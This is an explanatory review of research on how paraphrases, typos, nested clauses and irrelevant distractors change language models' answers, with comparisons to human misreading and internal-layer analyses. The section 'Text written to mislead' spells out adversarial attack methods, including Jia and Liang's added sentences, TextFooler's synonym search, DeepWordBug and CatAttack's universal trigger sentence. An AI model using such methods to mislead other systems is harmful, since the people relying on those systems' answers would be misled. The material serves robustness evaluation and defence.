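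The researchers also found that larger models lost more points on MMLU, and took this as a sign that they were less robust. However, small models have fewer points to lose. When words were replaced with synonyms, Gemma 3 1B fell from 38.8% to 36.1%, and Qwen3 235B fell from 85.5% to 76.1%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the small model kept 80% of its margin above chance and the large one kept 84%.

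To see how much the rankings changed, Kostić and colleagues used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The 23 models form 253 pairs. On MMLU with synonyms, only two or three pairs changed order (Kendall's τ = 0.98). With rearranged grammar, about 16 pairs changed order on each of SQuAD and AMEGA (τ = 0.87). GPT-4.1 Nano dropped from 8th to 12th on SQuAD with synonyms, but several models had scored nearly the same as it on the original questions.

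Older models also coped better with changes in grammar than with changes in wording. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) compared the probabilities that models gave to different versions of a sentence. The correlation between active and passive versions was 0.79–0.93. The correlation between versions with synonyms was 0.27–0.56, far below the figure for people's judgements.

### How a rewrite turns a right answer wrong

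Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took MMLU questions that two fairly large models had answered correctly and tested the models on six rewritten versions of each. Qwen3-32B got 193 of 2,394 rewrites wrong (8%), and Gemma 4 31B got 185 of 2,568 (7%). Some rewrites added irrelevant text, so not all of these failures come from paraphrasing.

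Qwen mostly failed on questions where its original margin in favor of the right answer was small. Given one rewrite that caused a failure and one that didn't, the failure would be on the question with the smaller margin about 87% of the time.

The researchers then reordered the answer options on a set of reading questions. In the main comparison, 32 rewrites made Qwen fail in at least one of four orders. Of these, 28 did so in only one order, and none in all four. A model that no longer understood the question and guessed among four options would fail in three of the four orders on average. The rewrites seem to have changed the outcome of close decisions rather than destroyed the model's understanding of the question.

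### Which changes do the most harm

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared up to 17 kinds of change to the text on six tasks. GPT-4o modified about 100 items for each kind of change in each task. People then checked that the new versions could still be solved and noted whether the right answer had changed.

Their score is the percentage of items on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a change spoils 8 answers out of 100 and rescues 7, the score is 15, though accuracy falls by only one point. They count rescued answers because a model that succeeds only with a particular wording is unreliable either way. These are the scores for GPT-5, a reasoning model:

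| Change | Example | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Math word problems | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "fantstic" | 7.1 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Capital letters | "The pRoFeSsOr" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive | "Tommy was beaten by Billy" | 9.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Casual style | "It's no fun seeing a kid suffer" | 14.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Singaporean English | "He dun wan say no" | 2.9 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
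| Negation | "They were not afraid of the robots" | 22.4 | 7.0 | 23.0 |

Negation hurt performance the most on all three tasks. Unlike the other changes in the table, it usually alters the meaning, and often the right answer as well. On the math problems, models often failed to account for the new condition, which Otmakhova and colleagues attribute to memorization. Adding "not" barely changes the text, so a model that relies on resemblance to a familiar problem will tend to miss its effect.

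Larger models coped much better with misspellings than with negation. On math problems, the score for misspellings (lower is better) fell from 10 with Llama 3.1 8B to 2 with the 405B version, while the score for negation fell only from 22 to 18. Telling GPT-5 what kind of change to expect did not consistently improve its performance.

Each figure is based on about 100 items, so differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again, especially on the instruction task, where a model writes a new text each time.

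### Spelling mistakes

Even a misspelling that looks trivial to a person usually splits a common word into unfamiliar tokens, so the model has to recover the word from the pieces and the context.

GPT-5 did this well when only a word or two was wrong. Heavier errors cause more trouble, at least for small models. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) added typos to 5% of characters, which gives a five-letter word about a 23% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). In a further test with three other kinds of typing error, Llama 3 8B still solved 87–90% of the GSM8K problems it had solved before. Phi-3.5, which has 3.8 billion parameters, solved only 60–72%. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that typing errors consistently lowered models' accuracy in Korean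 too.

### Nested clauses

The sentence "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one clause in the middle of another, which linguists call center embedding. Adding another clause gives "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", which is grammatical but much harder to read. Writers rarely nest clauses this deeply, so a model is unlikely to have memorized many examples.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, introduced CenterBench, a benchmark of 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half describe plausible events, such as a truck hitting a car. For the other half, a program gave each noun the verbs of another noun in the sentence, as in this example:

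"The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied."

A reader can work it out from the inside.

1. The nouns arrive in the order bicycle, airplane, train.
2. The first verb, "pedaled past", belongs to the last noun, so the train pedaled past the airplane.
3. "Whistled at" belongs to the airplane, so the airplane whistled at the bicycle.
4. "Taxied" belongs to the bicycle.

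Matching the verbs to the nouns by common sense gives a different and entirely wrong answer.

| Noun | What it did according to the grammar | What common sense suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Taxied | Pedaled |
| Airplane | Whistled | Taxied |
| Train | Pedaled | Whistled |

Each noun has six questions, for 9,720 in all. Easy questions ask what the person or thing it names did, or who acted on them. Medium questions ask how many people or things the sentence mentions, or identify one only by its role, as in "What did the entity that was startled do?" Hard questions ask about causes and consequences.

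The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, and then either the same model with reasoning switched on or, for DeepSeek, the reasoning model R1. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to 24–52% with six. Plausible and implausible sentences were about equally hard with one or two nested clauses. From three onwards, implausible ones were harder, and the gap grew to over 9 points with six. Claude's results on the easy questions show this most clearly:

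| Nested clauses | No reasoning, plausible | No reasoning, implausible | Reasoning, plausible | Reasoning, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Claude without reasoning apparently used the grammar when it was simple and relied more on plausibility as the nesting grew deeper. With reasoning, the gap at six clauses shrank from 38 points to under 3.

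The paper's headline figure, a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude without reasoning, is hard to reconcile with its detailed results. Averaged over all levels and difficulties, Claude's advantage on plausible sentences was about 8 points, nearly all of it from the easy questions. The two sets of sentences also used different nouns and verbs, so they weren't exact pairs, and awkward strings such as "pedaled past whistled at taxied" may account for part of the gap.

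On questions about the consequences of a noun's involvement, models without reasoning did slightly better on implausible sentences (20.4%) than on plausible ones (14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues think that familiar associations misled the models about the chain of events. The questions may also partly explain the low scores. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the official answer is "none", but a sensible reader might answer that the dog barked.

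### What the reasoning traces show

The models' written reasoning shows several kinds of error. In one sentence, the verb for the bicycle was "orbited", but Gemini chose "cycled around" because it made sense for a bicycle. In another, according to the grammar, a teacher read the mailman his rights, but Gemini concluded that nobody in the sentence had done so. DeepSeek got this one right after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning, and Claude needed only 601.

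Reasoning sometimes led models away from an easy correct answer. When asked how many people or things a sentence mentioned, DeepSeek and Claude both reached the correct number, four, but rejected it as they continued reasoning. Reasoning lowered Claude's score from 95.0% to 82.5% on the medium questions about implausible sentences with one nested clause.

These are selected examples, and a written chain of thought may not include everything that influenced an answer. The models date from early 2025, several generations ago.

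### How people compare on nested clauses

Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight of the sentences, with up to four nested clauses, to 24 people, whose accuracy on plausible sentences was 83% with one clause, 67% with two, 39% with three and 72% with four. Plausibility raised accuracy with two and four clauses, lowered it with three and made no difference with one. The researchers contrast this irregular pattern with the models' steady decline.

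The comparison is too small to support that contrast. Each percentage comes from three people answering six questions about a single sentence, so a confusing sentence or a careless participant could change it greatly. A proper human baseline would need many more sentences and readers.

### How people misread ordinary sentences

Decades of experiments show that people also read shallowly. In 1981, the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. This error, now called the Moses illusion, disappears if the question names Nixon instead, presumably because Nixon doesn't fit the biblical setting.

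"More people have been to Russia than I have" works in a similar way. "More people" needs another number of people for comparison, as in "than have been to Canada", but "than I have" doesn't supply one. Wellwood and colleagues found in 2018 that such sentences sound better when they describe something a person can do repeatedly. "Have been to Russia" sounds more acceptable than "graduated from high school", perhaps because readers compare how often people have been there instead of how many people have.

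Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro argue in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002) that such errors occur because people often build a representation that is only good enough for the task at hand. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", people correctly say that the baby played in the crib. But many also say that Anna dressed the baby, although the sentence means she dressed herself. People who make this error seem to keep their first interpretation even after the rest of the sentence has ruled it out.

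Ferreira also found that people sometimes misinterpret simple passives when the events are implausible. Some people who hear "The dog was bitten by the man" name the dog as the biter. BERT and Gemini made similar errors when BERT ignored who did what to whom on the HANS dataset and Gemini gave the bicycle the wrong verb.

A plausibility error shows that a model didn't use the full structure of the sentence on that occasion. People make the same kind of error, so it isn't evidence that the model processes language in an inhuman way. Most people can correct themselves when they reread the sentence, and writing out steps seems to help models do the same. Famous examples like the Moses question are poor tests for models because many web pages explain the trick.

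### Do models know what is grammatical?

Dentella, Günther and Leivada compared people and models in *Systematic Testing of Three Language Models Reveals Low Language Accuracy* (2023). They asked two versions of GPT-3 and the ChatGPT of the time whether 80 sentences, half of them correct, were grammatical. They asked each model about each sentence ten times, and gave the same sentences to 80 people.

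The models scored above chance on the grammatical sentences but below chance on the ungrammatical ones, because they tended to answer yes to everything. Their answers also changed when the question was repeated. People were more accurate and more consistent, and Dentella and colleagues concluded that such models are not good theories of human language.

Jennifer Hu, Mahowald and colleagues disputed this in *Language Models Align with Human Judgments on Key Grammatical Constructions* (2024). They used the same sentences but didn't ask the models a question. Instead, they compared the probability a model gave to a grammatical sentence with the probability it gave to a similar ungrammatical one. The model passes if

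log P(grammatical sentence) > log P(ungrammatical sentence)

By this measure, the models were highly accurate, and their probabilities also followed some of the finer variation in people's judgements.

An invented example shows how the same model could do badly on one test and well on the other. A positive score here means the model leans towards "yes".

| Sentence | Score | Answer | Correct answer |
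|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet are on the table. | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| The keys to the cabinet is on the table. | +1 | Yes | No |

The model gets only half the direct questions right, but it always scores the grammatical sentence higher than the ungrammatical one. A bias towards "yes" raises both scores equally, so comparing them cancels it out. Jennifer Hu's group avoided the bias altogether by using the probabilities of the sentences themselves.

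Dentella and her co-authors replied that this applies different standards to people and machines. The people had to judge each sentence, while the models only had to favour one sentence over another. Nobody can directly measure the probability a person's brain gives to a sentence.

Both sides are right about what their own test measures. There is good evidence from the probabilities that the models had learned the grammatical patterns, and from the direct answers that they couldn't reliably report them. Probabilities are the better measure of what a model picked up from its training, but proofreading a letter requires reliable direct answers.

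Newer models narrowed the gap on the direct question. In a later study by Dentella's group, GPT-4 was 80% accurate on four of the original sentence types, compared with 76% for people. GPT-4's lead came entirely from the grammatical sentences, and it still changed its answers slightly more often than people did.

### Where the changes do damage inside a model

Researchers have also tried to find out where in a network a change of wording has its effect. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can compare its internal numbers at each layer for two versions of a text. Most of this work uses small models.

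Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured whether the numbers reflect meaning or shared words. They used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a lookalike with most of the same words but a different meaning. For "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase might be "The cat fled from the dog" and the lookalike "The cat chased the dog". With d as the distance between the numbers for two sentences, a layer passes if

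d(original, paraphrase) < min(d(original, lookalike), d(paraphrase, lookalike))

Random distances would pass a third of the time. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, shared words caused errors at every depth. Performance often dipped around the middle layers and recovered in later ones. Two embedding models trained specifically to compare meanings, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, did almost perfectly when the lookalike named a different person or thing, but struggled when it changed only a colour or who did what to whom.

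These distances measure how similar two sentences look overall, but a model does not always use overall similarity to answer a question. A network could represent the dog's role correctly in a few numbers that barely affect the distance. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) similarly found that rewrites which keep a sentence's meaning can change the internal numbers more than edits that alter the meaning.

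Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, studied even smaller models, namely four sizes of GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters). When they mistyped 5% of the characters, the smallest GPT-2's typical probability for the next token fell by a factor of about 7. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms reduced it by a factor of only 1.3. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because changing 5% of characters affects far more than 5% of words and random typos are unpredictable. Typos also changed GPT-2's internal numbers more than shuffling part of the text did, but typos shift the positions of the tokens, which makes the layers hard to compare. In all six models, replacement words that a program chose to cause harm did more damage than random words in the same positions.

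Labiosa and colleagues ran a model on a misspelled problem, replaced one layer's activations with those from the clean version, and checked whether this restored the correct answer. In Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, this worked best in roughly the first eight layers. In Qwen2.5 14B, replacements in the first third of the layers corrected 73% of failed answers, compared with 42% in the last third. Random replacements corrected about 20%, so part of the effect did not come from restoring the clean text.

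The failures became clearly visible much later, in the last third of Phi-3.5's layers. In the early layers, the problems the model would get wrong looked much like those it would get right. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two paraphrases of a question whose answer was "Greek". The model's preference for the wrong answers, "film" and "English", emerged mainly in late layers.

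These findings are compatible, because a misspelling enters at the first layer and affects every later layer. An early repair gives the rest of the network good input, while a late one comes after the error has spread to other parts of the text. But the method worked reliably on only three of the models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Larger models handle misspellings much better, so they may correct them at a different stage.

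## Text written to mislead

Accidental typing errors are more or less random, but someone who wants a model to fail can try many errors and keep the one that changes the answer. Researchers call text adversarial if a person or program chose or constructed it because it makes a system answer wrongly, while a careful human reader would still answer correctly. The ANLI hypotheses that people wrote to fool strong models fit this definition.

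Someone trying to mislead a model can test many changes to a text until one works. If each small change to a question has an independent 5% chance of making the model fail, someone who tests 50 changes has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still be easy to mislead on purpose. Because adversarial text is chosen to cause failures, a model's score on it doesn't show how often the model fails in everyday use.

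Many tests fall between text that misleads by accident and a deliberate attack on a model. Their designers write a distracting sentence once and give it to every model, without searching for the version that lowers each model's performance the most.

### An extra sentence in a reading test

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences to the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD. One passage says that Peyton Manning, at 39, was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and that the previous record holder was John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A model correctly answered "John Elway" until the researchers added this sentence to the end:

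"Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

The model then answered "Jeff Dean". The new sentence shares many words with the question, but it is about a different game and a jersey number, so it doesn't conflict with the correct answer.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey, describes the method as a four-step operation.

1. A program changes important words in the question, such as "Super Bowl XXXIII" to "Champ Bowl XXXIV" and "38" to "37".
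2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the real one, here the name Jeff Dean.
3. It combines the changed question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar.

The attacker tries several such sentences on a model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. SQuAD's usual score, F1, measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Across 16 published models, average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. When the attacker could add ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four models fell to 7%.

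People did much better on the same kind of test. *Adversarial examples for evaluating reading comprehension systems* (2017), a blog post about the study, gives human performance on the unaltered benchmark as 91.2%. In Jia and Liang's own sample, people scored 92.6% on the original passages and 79.5% on the altered ones. But the 79.5% counts the worst result from up to five altered versions of each item, so ordinary mistakes also lower it. People scored 89.2% when the passages had a single added sentence, chosen without testing it on anyone.

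The models had apparently learned to look for a sentence that resembled the question, much as BERT relied on word overlap in HANS. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers have since used the same basic method on much stronger systems.

### Replacing words until the answer changes

TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), replaces words instead of adding them. It attacks text classifiers and NLI systems without access to their weights, using only the probability they assign to each label.

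1. The program deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's confidence in its original label drops: importance(w) = P(label | whole text) − P(label | text without w).
2. Starting with the most important word, it collects possible synonyms and keeps those that are the same part of speech.
3. It discards any synonym that changes the meaning of the sentence too much, according to a separate program that compares sentences.
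4. If one of the remaining synonyms changes the model's label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the program keeps the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

The third step is a weak point. The program might replace "contrived" with "engineered" in a film review, although "contrived" is a criticism and "engineered" isn't necessarily one. If the model then classifies the review differently, it may be classifying the new text correctly.

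*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested how such changes affect GPT-4o as a grader. GPT-4o read two long answers to a question and had to pick the one that people preferred. It was right 69.4% of the time on the original answers, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then searched for changes that fooled ModernBERT, a much smaller model, and gave the altered answers to GPT-4o.

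TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6% of its original value, to about 67.6%. DeepWordBug, which inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces letters in important words, lowered it by 10.7% of the original value, to about 62%. With 1,416 test items, the first drop could be due to chance, but the second is too large. GPT-4o might have done worse on changes chosen specifically to fool it.

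The spelling result is also hard to interpret. People had judged the answers without the typing errors, and a sensible grader may mark an answer down for bad spelling. If the errors were mostly in the better answer, a person might have changed their mind too.

### GSM-Symbolic and the small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) made distractors in arithmetic problems widely known. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. A template for the cookie problem might be "*N* bakes *a* batches of *b* dozen cookies, and *c* people share them equally", with the answer 12*ab*/*c*.

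Scores varied from one set of altered problems to another. Most models scored lower on average than they had on the original problems, though the strongest lost little. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

The researchers then added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer, a variant they called GSM-NoOp. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is

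44 + 58 + 2 × 44 = 190,

because small kiwis are still kiwis. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% with such clauses, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns and did not genuinely reason.

They didn't release the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, had to make their own. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one that left the answer unchanged but could plausibly distract a reader. They also wrote neutral clauses for comparison. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B when it wrote out its steps:

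| Added to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% |
| A neutral clause without numbers | 94.1% |
| A relevant clause that requires one more step | 91.2% |
| A neutral clause with the distractor's numbers | 89.8% |
| A distracting clause | 78.0% |

Adding a clause that required extra work lowered the score by less than 4 points, while adding a distracting clause that required none lowered it by 17. The score of Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, fell from 85.9% to 55.6% with the distracting clauses.

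### How much of the drop could be chance

The evidence from changed names and numbers is weaker than the evidence from irrelevant clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the variation in scores between sets as a sign that the models' reasoning was fragile. But if a model has a 95% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Its scores on most sets would then fall between about 91% and 99%, even if no version were harder than any other. The variation does show that a model solves some templates in one set and misses them in another, because a model that always solved the same 95 templates would score exactly 95% on every set. But occasional arithmetic slips could cause this just as well as a dependence on familiar wording.

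The comparison with the original problems has a similar weakness. Each template has only one original version, so the original score also has a standard error of about 2 points, and a drop of a point or two for one model means little. Many models' scores dropped together, which is less likely to be chance. However, the models all answered the same 100 original problems, so if those happened to have unusually easy numbers, every model would appear to get worse. For example, replacing 4 × 12 with 43 × 87 tests the same reasoning with harder arithmetic.

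Chance can't explain the drop with irrelevant clauses. Even if Llama always got all 50 versions of a template right or all 50 wrong, the 5,000 problems would be equivalent to 100 independent ones, and an accuracy of 78% would have a standard error of about 4 points. Llama's loss of 17 points is about four times that.

### Distractors and reasoning models

A reasoning model could identify an irrelevant clause as it writes out its steps, or it could try to use the clause in its solution. In 2025, Rajeev and colleagues showed with CatAttack that a sentence can cause errors even when it is unrelated to the problem. They used a cheaper model to search for such sentences, then tested them on reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

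Doubling a small error rate lowers accuracy only slightly, for example from 98% to 96%. The result matters more for security than for average performance, because an attacker can add the same sentence to any problem without knowing the problem.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on 11 existing datasets, including questions about documents, mathematics and tasks that require tools. The study added either ordinary noise (a random document or an unrelated conversation) or a "hard negative", a text that a language model wrote to mislead on the specific question.

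| Added text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Unrelated conversation | 62.5 | 59.4 | 54.9 |
| Hard negative | 48.0 | 47.6 | 50.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 38% with hard negatives. The drop of up to 80% in the paper's abstract comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters.

The scoring method also makes the losses look larger. Lee and colleagues average the 11 scores s₁, …, s₁₁ with the harmonic mean,

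11 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₁),

which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The small model's score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and this accounts for much of its 80% loss. With an ordinary average, it loses about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro loses about 29%.

Those are still large losses, but they vary greatly between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. On MultiHop-RAG, where a model has to combine information from several documents, it fell from 84 to 33. In mathematics, a model can check a suggestion by doing the calculation, but a false document may look just like a true one, and a person without other sources might also believe it. Lee and colleagues filtered out added texts that helped with the questions, but this doesn't show that people could still answer the questions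 with the remaining texts present.

They also report that accuracy fell as the models wrote longer chains of thought on questions with distractors. This doesn't prove that the extra length lowered accuracy. A model may write more because it is already going wrong, and harder questions tend to produce both longer answers and more errors.

### Three kinds of irrelevant detail

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, looked more closely at which details distract a model. They added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems in Bangla, averaging 2.7 distractors per problem. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker with mathematical training checked that the answers stayed the same, which left 3,685 problems. The cookie problem can illustrate the three kinds of distractor they used.

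| Kind of distractor | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The same kind of thing, but someone else's | Beth's neighbour bakes five batches. |
| A property that has no bearing on the question | Each cookie weighs 30 grams. |
| An event that makes no difference in the end | Beth planned to bake two more batches but ran out of flour. |

The two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, lost 14–20 percentage points. The larger one fell from 88.0% to 70.5% on one set of problems and from 81.1% to 66.9% on the other. Models that weren't trained to reason at length lost up to 41 points. One of them lost only 3, but it had solved just 26% of the original problems, so its score had less room to fall.

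The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens as the standard models, partly because they normally write more. They used around 1,800–2,100 tokens on the original problems. The distractors roughly doubled this, to about 3,500–3,800, and made the answers less accurate.

These were small models working in a language with relatively little training text, so stronger models would probably lose less on the same problems, though evidence about them is limited. SaliTrap is the nearest test of newer models, but its requests involve impossible plans, whereas these problems can be solved and contain an irrelevant detail.

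### Is it reasonable to use every detail?

People normally mention things for a reason. If a school problem says that five kiwis were smaller than average, a student might suspect that the teacher wants them left out, and the word "but" strengthens that suspicion. A model that subtracts the small kiwis might therefore understand the story perfectly but misjudge what the question's author wanted.

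The simplest version of this objection is that models treat every number as useful. Qu and Gomes's comparison shows that this explains only a small part of the loss. For Llama 3.3 70B, a neutral clause without numbers lowered the score by about 1 point, and adding the distractor's numbers to a neutral clause lowered it by about 4 more. The remaining 12 points of the loss came from putting the same numbers in a clause that sounded relevant.

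A stronger form of the objection remains, because a clause that sounds relevant might lead a reasonable reader to think it matters. Distractors about events that make no difference are a better test of this. If Beth planned to bake two more batches but ran out of flour, a reader can tell from that sentence alone that she didn't bake them, and has no reason to count the extra cookies even if they assume the sentence must be important. Yet error rates on problems with this kind of distractor ranged from 27% to 86% across the groups of models that Al Nazi and colleagues compared. Some of those errors would have happened without the distractor, but the range is similar to that for irrelevant properties (24–81%).

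Only people's answers to the same problems can show how much of the effect is due to misleading wording. Jia and Liang's results are reassuring about their added sentences, which lowered human readers' scores by about 3 points when nobody selected the worst version. But their readers had to find a name or phrase in a passage, not guess which facts a maths teacher considered important. The checks by Qu and Gomes and by Al Nazi and colleagues establish that the official answer is still correct, but not how often other people would reach it.

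Children can make this kind of mistake. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most combined the numbers, typically answering 36. The pupils surely knew that sheep don't determine a captain's age, but they had learned that a problem in class has an answer and that you find it by using the numbers. A model trained on thousands of school problems could pick up the same habit.

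So a wrong answer to the kiwi problem is poor evidence that a model has no idea what the story describes, but it does show that an expectation about school problems can override the story. This weakness matters in practice because real emails, contracts and medical notes often contain numbers that are irrelevant to the question.

### Where the distractor does its damage

Qu and Gomes also looked inside Llama 3.3 70B to see which part of its problem-solving goes wrong. They propose that the model works in four stages, which they illustrate with a GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much she makes per day.

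| Stage | What happens to the problem | Completed by layer (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | The ducks and Janet drop out, leaving an amount produced, two amounts used and a price | 22 |
| Operation planning | The model settles on (x − y − z) × u | 36 |
| Operand binding | The numbers go in: (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 |
| Computation | The result is 18 | 80 |

Probes at the point just before the answer support three of these stages. Before layer 22, a probe could detect names and other story words with up to 78% accuracy, but at that layer its accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing. The numbers used in the calculation became readable at layer 40, and the final answer towards layer 80. Operation planning is harder to probe because the same plan can take different forms. For example, Janet's income can also be written as 2 × 16 − 2 × 7.

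The researchers therefore located the planning stage by copying internal numbers from one problem to another. They used the same method to find the damage, with pairs of problems that Llama solved with a neutral clause but failed with a distracting one. At one layer at a time, they replaced the internal numbers for the text of the failed problem with those from the solved one. They then measured how much of the gap in log-probability this closed:

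ρ = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_failed) / (ℓ_solved − ℓ_failed)

Here, ℓ is the log-probability of the right answer. A ρ of 1 means the replacement fully restored the model's confidence in the right answer, and a ρ of 0 means it had no effect.

ρ was 1 up to layer 22 but had fallen to 0.10 by layer 36. By then, the model had apparently formed a wrong plan for solving the problem, and it was too late to correct the representation of the text. If the distractor had only caused the model to put the wrong numbers into a correct plan, this correction should have kept working in later layers. In a separate test with problems that differed only in their numbers, ρ was still 0.62 at layer 39 and dropped to 0.26 at layer 40.

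### Repairing the plan

The planning stage depends heavily on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Qu and Gomes picked out 297 heads between layers 23 and 36 that reacted to the distracting clause. Of these, 163 made the model more likely to start a sentence using the clause, and 134 made it less likely.

When the researchers switched off all 297 heads, Llama solved only 2% of the ordinary problems it had solved before. When they switched off 297 random heads from other layers instead, it still solved 98% of them. Two people classified a sample of the failures without knowing which heads were off. They agreed that 91% of the sampled failures with the original heads off involved a wrong or incomplete plan, compared with 10% of those with the random heads off. The original heads therefore matter for choosing operations as well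 as for handling distractors.

Doubling the output of the 134 heads that resist the distractor corrected 51% of the problems Llama had failed. Doubling a similar number of random heads corrected 19%, so only about 32 points of the improvement are specific to the chosen heads. Any disturbance was bound to correct some problems, since Llama had got them all wrong. Doubling the 163 heads that favour the distractor corrected 33%, which doesn't fit a simple division into helpful and harmful heads. Qu and Gomes explain that each head also has other functions, and that doubling its output strengthens them all.

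The same general pattern appeared in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but boosting the heads helped less, gaining at most 15 points over random heads. All three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The probe results also come from problems that Llama solved without writing any steps, which it did only 24% of the time. When it writes steps, the model can plan again at every line, so a sequence of four stages is probably a simplification.

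Still, the experiments weaken the argument that a wrong answer shows a complete lack of reasoning. A distractor can lead these models to choose the wrong operations while the rest of their method still works, much as absurd content interfered with the syllogisms about apples.

### Training against distractors

If distractors disrupt one part of an otherwise sound method, practicing with them might strengthen that part. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a model invent misleading hints and learn to resist them. For each mathematics problem q, training works as follows.

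1. The model tries to solve the problem eight times.
2. It writes two hints that sound plausible but lead away from the solution.
3. It tries the problem eight more times with each hint.
4. A program checks the answers. The model gets a reward for solving problems, with or without a hint, and a separate reward for each hint h that lowers its success rate.

The reward for a hint is

R(h) = p̂(q) − p̂(q, h),

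where p̂ is the share of correct attempts. If the model solves a problem seven times out of eight without the hint and three times with it, the hint earns 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. A hint earns little on a problem that the model could hardly solve anyway. As the model learns to resist its old hints, it has to find new ones, and this worked better than training on a fixed collection.

The training improved Qwen3 4B's performance on ordinary mathematics. Its average on seven benchmarks, without any hints, rose from 47.8% to 58.0%. Two standard methods with the same training budget reached 52.1% and 53.7%.

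The evidence on distractors is more mixed. These are the points that Qwen3 4B lost when the researchers added irrelevant text:

| Type of question | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 19.03 | 16.21 |
| Average | 10.46 | 8.06 |

The model became much harder to distract on MMLU, but it still lost 16 points on elementary science and didn't improve on school arithmetic, where the loss was already small. The comparison leaves out the two standard training methods, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice at reasoning rather than from the hints.

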